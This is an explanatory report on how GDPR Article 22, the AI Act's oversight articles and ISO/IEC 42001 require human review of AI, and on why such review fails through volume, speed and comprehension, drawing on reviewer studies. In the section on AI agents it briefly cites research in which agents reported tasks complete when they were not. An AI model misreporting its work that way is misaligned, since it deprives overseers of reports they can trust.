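# What happens to AI compliance rules when the human review they require becomes impossible

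## What the rules ask of human reviewers

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, banks use it to score borrowers, and police forces use it to match faces against databases. Several laws and standards permit these uses as long as people stay involved. Sometimes a person must take part in the decision itself, but sometimes it is enough for someone to review a case on request, or to watch the system and be able to switch it off.

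Human review means that a person examines an individual output or decision and can change it. Human oversight is broader and means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop a system, though they don't necessarily look at each output. The difference matters most when a system produces too much, or works too fast, for staff to follow. An organisation that must review every case will eventually run out of reviewers' hours, but it may keep up for much longer if it only has to oversee the system.

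The rules come from three sources. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers decisions that organisations make about people from their personal data. The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, covers AI systems and sets the strictest duties for risky uses. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI. Together they contain four duties that are often all called "human in the loop": involving a person before a decision, providing a person on request, designing and staffing a system so that people can oversee it, and following the controls an organisation has set for itself.

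### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A bank's refusal of a loan is a typical case. The rule includes decisions based on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if an employee of the bank takes a meaningful part in the decision before it is final. A signature with no influence on the outcome does not count as meaningful, and regulators have developed tests for what does.

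Article 22(1) of the GDPR lets the controller (the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data) either involve a person in each decision or automate fully and rely on an exception, so it does not strictly require a human reviewer. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law.

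When a controller relies on consent or a contract for a fully automated decision, Article 22(3) requires it, at a minimum, to let the affected person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The machine decides alone, and a human gets involved only if somebody asks. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) treats this as a separate mechanism from the human involvement in Article 22(1), where a human is an essential part of making the decision.

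The exception for decisions authorised by law is looser. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but, as Lazcoz and de Hert point out, the GDPR does not specify which ones. If a computer rejects someone's benefit claim under such a law, that person may have no right to a human reviewer unless the national parliament included one. The parallel rule for police is stricter. Article 11 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data, in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), permits solely automated adverse decisions only under a law that gives people at least the right to human intervention.

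Article 22(4) further limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. A controller may use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must have safeguards in either case.

Scholars have disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a ban or a right that somebody must invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, stress how far-reaching the consequences are, both for the people concerned and for the organisations that use such systems. If the article is a ban, a bank that automates its refusals without a valid exception breaks the law with the first refusal. If it is a right to invoke, the bank may carry on until a customer objects, and the amount of human review depends on how many customers know that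 they can. Lazcoz and de Hert read it as a ban, in line with the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, most of the literature and two Dutch district courts. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, so the ban is now the working assumption. (The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its own version of Article 22.)

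Lazcoz and de Hert looked for the reasons for requiring a person by studying the preparatory work for the EU's 1995 data protection directive, whose Article 15 was the forerunner of Article 22. One purpose was to let people contest decisions that affect them. They consider accountability the more important purpose. With a person in the process, the controller remains responsible for the decision and can show that it followed the law.

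In their view, authorities rarely enforced Article 15, and organisations found it easy to get round. Affected people may also not notice that Article 22 gives them no individual right to learn about, or speak to, the human whose involvement took the decision outside Article 22(1). A rejected borrower who is told that "a member of staff decided" has no direct way, under that article, to find out what the member of staff did.

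Involving people before every decision takes far more work than providing them on request, because the workload grows with the number of decisions rather than the number of requests. In a hypothetical example, a lender decides 10,000 applications a day. To stay outside Article 22(1) by human involvement, it needs somebody to take a real part in all 10,000. If it can rely on the contract exception, and one applicant in a hundred asks for a human, it needs staff for 100.

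### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act attaches its duties to a system, rather than to a decision as the GDPR does. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. When an employer buys a CV-sorting tool, the company that sells it is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

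A bank can take its decisions outside Article 22(1) of the GDPR by involving a person in each one, but that does not remove its system from the AI Act's high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk because it does not change the system's purpose. The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act. A CV-sorting tool can easily fall under both, and an employer that complies with the AI Act may still be making solely automated decisions that the GDPR forbids.

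Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

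Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. With a CV-sorting tool as the example, they are:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. A recruiter might need to know that the tool handles foreign qualifications badly, and would need some way to notice if the share of shortlisted applicants suddenly halved.
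- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The duty extends to awareness only. Nobody has to show that the recruiter is free of the bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees a score of 70 has to know whether it is a percentage, a rank or something else.
- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
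- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Only the power to override, in point (d), comes close to human review. The recruiter must be able to overturn a rejection, but nothing in the paragraph obliges them to open every rejected application and consider doing so. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which also suggests that they need not routinely review every output.

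There may be exceptions to this general position. Oversight must be effective and match the risk, so some systems may require a person to check each output, for instance where a single error would be grave and irreversible. The duty to review would then come from the particular risk. A power to override is also of little use if the reviewer has no occasion to use it, as when a recruiter may reverse rejections but rejected applications never reach the recruiter's screen and no alert picks out the doubtful ones.

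The provider must enable the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives it some discretion. A simple tool that only makes recommendations may need clear instructions and little else, and an abrupt halt might be the wrong safeguard for a surgical robot in mid-operation. But this qualifier appears in paragraph 4 and does not limit the basic requirement in paragraph 1 that people can effectively oversee the system. On a plain reading, a provider may adjust the means of oversight but may not leave a high-risk system without any.

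The hard case is a system that works too fast or too obscurely for anyone to intervene usefully. Its provider could argue that a human power to intervene is not "appropriate" there. One could equally argue that a system nobody can effectively oversee fails paragraph 1, and that the provider may not sell it for a high-risk use. The text seems to favour the stricter reading, but no court has ruled on it. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) still left guidance on the high-risk requirements for later. Such guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14.

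Under Article 26(2), as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, along with "the necessary support". The list does not mention time, though one could perhaps read it into "support". The Act also does not set a number of overseers or a ratio of overseers to outputs. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has indicated.

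Article 14 does not generally require a person to review every output of a high-risk system. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so if those instructions call for a person to confirm every output, the deployer has a duty to do so. A provider that wants to limit its own exposure has some reason to write such an instruction, whether or not its customers have the staff to follow it.

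Deployers also have duties that do not require reviewing cases one by one. They must monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

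### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) is the exception, because it does require people to review individual outputs. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing, for example, their faces with images in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it. Legislators included this requirement because of the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person concerned.

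According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Recital 73, the two-person check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people can belong to the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and it can be enough that the system automatically records both verifications in its logs. Those log entries are good evidence that two people pressed a button, but weaker evidence that either of them looked closely at the faces.

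The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exemption can remove the check from many of the users for whom it would matter most. The exemption is not automatic, since it depends on such a law. In a country that has one for all four fields, the rule would bind mainly private companies and other public bodies.

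Police still need some human involvement when they use "post-remote" identification, in which the system searches recorded material instead of a live feed. Under Article 26(10), they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output, and the paragraph contains no exemption that national law could invoke. It does not require a second person, however, or specify how much the officer must add to the match.

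### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these AI Act duties binds anyone yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, for which the original date was August 2027.

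The legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were all late. They concluded that keeping the original date risked raising compliance costs by more than they could justify. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so providers still had no harmonised standard for human oversight.

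The stated reasons do not include a finding that human oversight is unworkable, and the amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the member states' governments rejected that in favour of fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. The duties will therefore begin on schedule even if the standards are late again, unless the legislators postpone them again.

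Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to that type and model only after a significant change in its design. This grace period covers operators, including deployers. An employer that uses a CV-sorting tool first sold in 2026 may therefore have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign people to oversee it until the design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

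For AI in products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases it can limit the application of several of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. Machinery has moved out of the Act's direct regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

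As of late November 2026, the dates had not been postponed again. The European Parliament's October timeline lists both new dates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, still gives 2 December 2027 as the date when another duty begins for deployers of Annex III systems, which is to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights.

### An organisation's own controls

Unlike the two laws, ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for AI management systems. An organisation that adopts it assesses its risks, selects controls to deal with them, documents those controls and checks that its staff follow them. Human review can be one of the controls. The organisation decides its form and frequency, and an auditor can then check whether practice matches the documents. Because the standard is not harmonised under the AI Act, certification creates no presumption of compliance with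 Article 14. It also has no bearing on whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR.

| Duty | Who | What they examine | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement that takes a decision outside GDPR Article 22(1) | A person at the controller who can change the outcome | Each decision | Before the decision is final | Already applies |
| Human intervention under GDPR Article 22(3) | A person acting for the controller | A decision that the affected person questions | On request | Already applies |
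| Oversight under AI Act Articles 14 and 26(2) | People assigned by the deployer, using means designed or specified by the provider | The system's operation, and individual outputs where needed | While the system is in use | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Two-person check under AI Act Article 14(5) | At least two competent people, unless a law exempts the use | Each remote biometric match that the deployer wants to act on | Before any action | 2 December 2027 |
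| Controls under ISO/IEC 42001 | Whomever the organisation assigns | Whatever its own controls cover | As its own documents specify | Voluntary |

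## Three ways human review becomes impossible

A bank that wants to keep its loan decisions outside Article 22(1) of the GDPR needs people to take a real part in every one. This can become impossible because there are too many decisions for its staff (volume), because the harm becomes permanent before anyone can react (speed), or because the staff cannot tell whether the system's output is right (comprehension). These problems need different remedies. For example, hiring more reviewers helps with volume, but not if none of them can judge the output.

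### Volume

Review fails on volume when it needs more hours than the reviewers have. The hours needed each day are:

reviewer hours = decisions per day × share sent to review × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a system makes 200,000 decisions a day and a person must spend 4 minutes reviewing each one. That would take about 13,300 hours a day, or about 1,900 reviewers working 7 hours each. Ten reviewers would have 70 hours between them, or about 1.26 seconds per case, which is hardly enough to read an applicant's name. To give them 4 minutes per case, the organisation could send only about 0.5% of decisions to review, or 1,050 a day.

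Whether review is feasible depends heavily on how many minutes each review takes. An organisation can measure this by timing careful reviewers who have no backlog. If it instead divides its staff hours by the number of cases, review will always look feasible, even if the result is only a few seconds per case.

Cases can also wait a long time even if there are enough hours on paper. They arrive unevenly, and a reviewer with nothing to do in a quiet hour cannot save that hour for a busy one. The backlog from a busy hour only clears in spare time, and reviewers who are almost fully occupied have very little of it. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, there is one reviewer, cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length. The average wait is then the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 4-minute reviews, that gives:

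| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 6 hours 36 minutes |

Waits are shorter when ten reviewers share a queue, since one of them is more likely to be free. But the waits still climb steeply near full capacity, from under 3 minutes at 90% to nearly 40 minutes at 99%. Above 100%, the wait keeps growing. If 1,100 cases a day reach ten reviewers who can together handle 1,050, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after 21 working days it equals a full day's work.

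Some of the best data on such overload come from software companies, which log both code changes and reviews. The laws on automated decisions do not generally require code review, so these companies are free to drop it when it gets in the way. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its technology chief had set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. (A pull request is a proposed code change that a developer submits for review.)

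Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by moving review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

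The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses many defects and incidents. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so the increase in volume may be larger than elsewhere.

### Speed

Human review is too slow when harm becomes irreversible before a person can stop it. The test compares the time until the harm becomes irreversible with the time a person needs to notice the action, understand it, decide what to do and intervene.

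Suppose a system emails a false payment demand to 5,000 customers within a minute, and its supervisor notices after ten minutes. The supervisor can send a correction but cannot unsend the emails. A bank can reverse a mortgage refusal a week later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. Review therefore has to happen before the harm becomes permanent to prevent it, even when the decision itself can be reversed later.

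Emergency controls do not always solve this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone specified those events in advance. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, and some actions leave none. The paper argues that Article 14(4) of the AI Act naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, and can halt or reverse it. This argument is based on how such systems work, not on timings from real incidents, so it is hard to say how often people are too slow.

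An organisation can often avoid the problem by making the system wait. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that later review isn't enough for an irreversible action, such as a payment, an email to a third party or a change to a live database, if the risk assessment finds that it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs safeguards such as a prompt that asks a person to confirm the action first. On their reading, Article 14 does not require prior approval if the risk is acceptable without it, except for biometric identification.

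When fast actions are held for approval, they form a queue, and the problem becomes their number rather than their speed. Holding actions for approval can work for payments, but not for an automatic brake or a defence against a cyberattack, where the delay would cause the harm. Trading algorithms also act too fast for case-by-case approval, so their regulators rely on pre-set limits and stop controls.

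### Comprehension

Review fails on comprehension when the reviewer cannot judge whether an output is right, even with plenty of time. An organisation can test this by giving its reviewers past cases with known answers, including some that the system got wrong, and letting them take as long as they like. If they cannot pick out the errors better than by guessing, extra hours or extra colleagues with the same skills will not help. (Reviewers may also accept errors that they are able to spot, which is the separate problem of automation bias.)

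Some decisions can't be tested against a known answer. If a bank rejects a loan applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid, so a reviewer can't check the bank's prediction. The reviewer may still be able to check the facts behind the decision, such as whether the bank recorded the right income or confused two people with the same name.

In some fields, AI systems now answer difficult questions more accurately than the people who might check them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of GPQA, a test with doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts answer about 65% correctly. The best model scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and about 94% by 2026. Experts may still be able to review the answers, since it is often easier to check a solution than to find one. But when an expert's answer to such a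 question differs from the model's, the expert is now more likely to be wrong, so it is hard to know when to override the model.

The World Economic Forum article also argues that reviewers lose their skills if they only check AI work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may no longer notice when an important clause is missing. The claim seems plausible, but the article supports it with an illustration rather than measurements of lawyers.

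Programmers already report some difficulty understanding AI-generated code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This is suggestive at best, because a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey and confidence is a weak measure of understanding.

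### Why AI agents make all three worse

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Because one task can involve dozens of actions, the capacity formula gains another factor:

reviewer hours = tasks per day × actions per task × share sent to review × minutes per review ÷ 60

Imagine a company whose agents handle 500 tasks a day, with 40 actions each. At one minute per action, reviewing all 20,000 actions takes about 333 hours, which is a day's work for 48 people. If only two actions per task are irreversible and the company reviews just those, the work falls to about 17 hours, which three people can do in a day.

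Nannini and colleagues suggest that while an action waits for approval, the agent should carry on with steps that do not depend on it. Otherwise the delays would tempt organisations to review less. Their approach also requires matching the level of oversight to the risk of each action, which they say no existing system can do.

Some evidence suggests that agents create more work for reviewers than earlier AI tools did. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Assistants, which suggest code while a person writes it, raised the number of pull requests by a statistically insignificant 5%, while agents raised it by 23%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

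Agents worsen the speed problem because they can act on a mistake many times before anyone sees it. If an agent takes 40 actions per task and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of its tasks will contain at least one error. Gardhouse and colleagues add that several agents may interact with one another at a speed and scale that people can't follow.

Reviewers also have more trouble understanding what an agent has done. A reviewer who sees one action at a time may approve forty harmless-looking steps that together do damage. The agent's account of its work may be false. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the underlying system showed they had not. A reviewer who relied on those reports could not have noticed, so reviewers have to check the system itself, which takes longer.

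### How much people still review

Despite these pressures, people still review a great deal of AI's work. In Chen and Stratton's data, firms that adopted agents took longer over code reviews, asked for revisions more often and left more comments. They wrote more code but did not complete significantly more software. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting Ars Technica on the same study, reports that the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. About 80% of the firms used some AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments.

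The software blogger Chris Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a large increase in code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew that claim in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) after reading the study's November update, which covers 655 firms. After these firms adopted agents, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and the labour spent on reviews by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff suspects that firms which pay for engineering analytics, as all of these do, are more disciplined than most, and notes that the data do not cover outages.

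These results differ from those of He and colleagues, whose company let much of its code bypass human review. That company had a public output target, which may help explain why it did not let the review queue grow. Chen and Stratton's sample is far larger, so it is better evidence of what firms typically do, at least in software. Many firms in the sample seem to have accepted delays and moved staff into reviewing.

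Google also still relies on people to develop its AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The report says some parts of that work are becoming automated, "but humans remain involved". This is good evidence that people take part in the work, but weaker evidence that they review it, because someone can steer an agent towards a change without reading the result closely.

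### Impossible or just unaffordable

Organisations sometimes call human review impossible when it is just expensive or slow. Review is impossible only if it would still fail after the organisation hired as many qualified people as it needed and slowed the system down as far as necessary. If those steps would make review work, the organisation has declined to pay for it or to wait for it.

By this test, reviewing the 200,000 daily decisions is possible if 1,900 people could do it competently. If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, the total is about €533,000 a day, or €2.67 per decision. A lender that earns several hundred euros on a typical loan could probably afford that, but a website that filters user comments could not.

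Qualified reviewers may be scarce, however. In the November data that Woodruff reports, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. New staff would first have to learn the code, so a firm can't quickly expand its review capacity. This limits capacity for months, perhaps longer, but training can eventually ease the shortage.

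Running a system too fast for human review is usually a choice as well, unless waiting would cause harm. Review comes closest to being impossible when people can't understand what they are reviewing. Even then, the organisation may have chosen a system that nobody can check over a simpler one that its staff could have checked.

Some of the legal literature blurs the distinction between what oversight costs and whether it can work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a "human oversight paradox", in which rules that require human control conflict with the autonomy of AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues separate the two issues more clearly, and note that supervision undermines an agent's main selling point, its ability to operate alone. A company that buys agents to save labour will dislike paying people to watch them, but it can still do so.

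The GDPR offers little relief to organisations that find human review too expensive. The exceptions to Article 22(1) do not include a heavy workload. A company could argue that the number of applications makes automation necessary for a contract, but it would have to show why it could not hire more people.

The AI Act is less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers' general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly require them to set up complex oversight. If they are right, some deployers could decline to staff such oversight without clearly breaking the Act. Their reading is more convincing for vague instructions than for an instruction to have a person confirm every output.

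If a rule requires human review and no amount of money or time would make that review work, the organisation may have to stop using the system for that purpose. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements, which include human oversight.

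## What human reviewers catch and miss

An organisation can have enough reviewers, with enough time and skill, and still gain little from them. Review improves decisions only if reviewers change the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. Researchers have measured how often reviewers do each in experiments with known answers.

### Doctors who follow a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system that people trust starts to fail in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). With an AI recommendation for each recording, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They believed that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had in fact set the recommendations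 by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten.

Accuracy among participants working with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants who judged the recordings without the AI did about as well at the end as at the start, so the recordings had not become noticeably harder. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the participants working with it overrode 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

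Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves instead of starting from the AI's suggestion. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the participants who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Some people in the first group reached the right answer on their own, then gave it up. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led these participants to doubt themselves rather than the system.

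After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The AI Act imposes a duty to suspend a system that seems to present a risk, but a hospital that relies on its physicians to notice the risk may never learn that it has to act.

The experiment simulated a harsher failure than most real ones, since few systems go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. In other ways the participants' task was easier than a working doctor's, because they could replay each recording as often as they liked and had no patients waiting.

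An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions misled reviewers even more. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

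Training in AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the trial's 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to spot a language model's errors. They then worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to the newsletter, these physicians still anchored on the AI's confident advice. The trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because everyone in it had received the training.

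### Recruiters and bankers who distrust the AI

The doctors in these experiments relied on the AI too much. In the largest experiment on hiring and lending, people often ignored the AI but still did not prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran that experiment mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

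The researchers first recruited 528 people as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that it might lead them to discriminate.

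Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

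Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, despite their aversion to AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because people overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. So people can override an AI often and still discriminate, even when they know it is biased.

The stakes were small (participants earned a few euros), and hiring someone to add up numbers is simpler than filling a real job. But interviews with 13 participants gave some idea of what might happen at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The Joint Research Centre concluded in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that organisations should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions as well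 as relying on individual overseers.

Some doctors also ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI correctly identified every severe case of this heart valve narrowing. The cardiologists had misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases on their own, and their reports changed little after they saw the AI's results, especially the reports of the most experienced. The AI did help them report faster and agree with one another more often.

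### How review can add errors

Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong output or by reversing a correct one. If the AI is usually right, they have far more opportunities to make the second mistake.

Take an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Its reviewers catch and correct 30% of the errors but also wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. They fix 60 errors and add 98, so the total rises from 200 to 238. In general:

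errors after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r]

Here N is the number of decisions, e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and r is the share of correct outputs that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if e is greater than r ÷ (c + r). With c at 30% and r at 1%, the break-even point is an error rate of about 3.2%. The same reviewers do harm below it and good above it:

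| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |

If a provider reduces its system's error rate from 5% to 2%, human review will start to add more errors than it corrects, even though the reviewers are as good as before. Their managers may not notice, because the reviewers look diligent. At the 2% error rate they reverse 158 decisions, but 98 of those reversals are mistakes.

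A catch rate of 30% is realistic for some tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several published figures from medicine. In one experiment, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and found 62% of them on average, with individual results from 42% to 92%.

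The 1% rate of wrongful reversals may be too low. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors but also disputed 10% of the correct ratings. If they reversed every rating they disputed, they would reduce errors only where the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. People may well be quicker to dispute a rating in a study than to reverse a decision at work, so the rate of wrongful reversals at work could be lower than 10%.

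In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it were right 81% of the time, so people made a good system's results worse. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, the physicians did better than it did but worse than people working without the AI.

The arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, though they often aren't. If the 60 corrected errors would have denied people benefits they were entitled to, and the 98 new ones pay benefits to people who don't qualify, many people would still want the review. The review is worthwhile here if correcting an error does at least 1.6 times as much good as adding one does harm. The law may also require human review for reasons other than accuracy, such as accountability. Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for systems that outperform their reviewers.

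Checking also takes time, and it may take more than it saves even where it reduces errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a financial brief that takes 27 minutes to check, where a missed error wastes ten hours. If the check finds every error, it saves time on average once the error rate exceeds 4.5% (27 ÷ 600 minutes). In the paper's tests, an AI reviewer checked more when its instructions stated a higher error rate. The paper did not test whether people do the same.

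### Approval fatigue

Automation bias can affect the first case someone reviews, whereas approval fatigue builds up over many reviews. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue as what happens when users have to keep approving an agent's actions and stop paying close attention to them.

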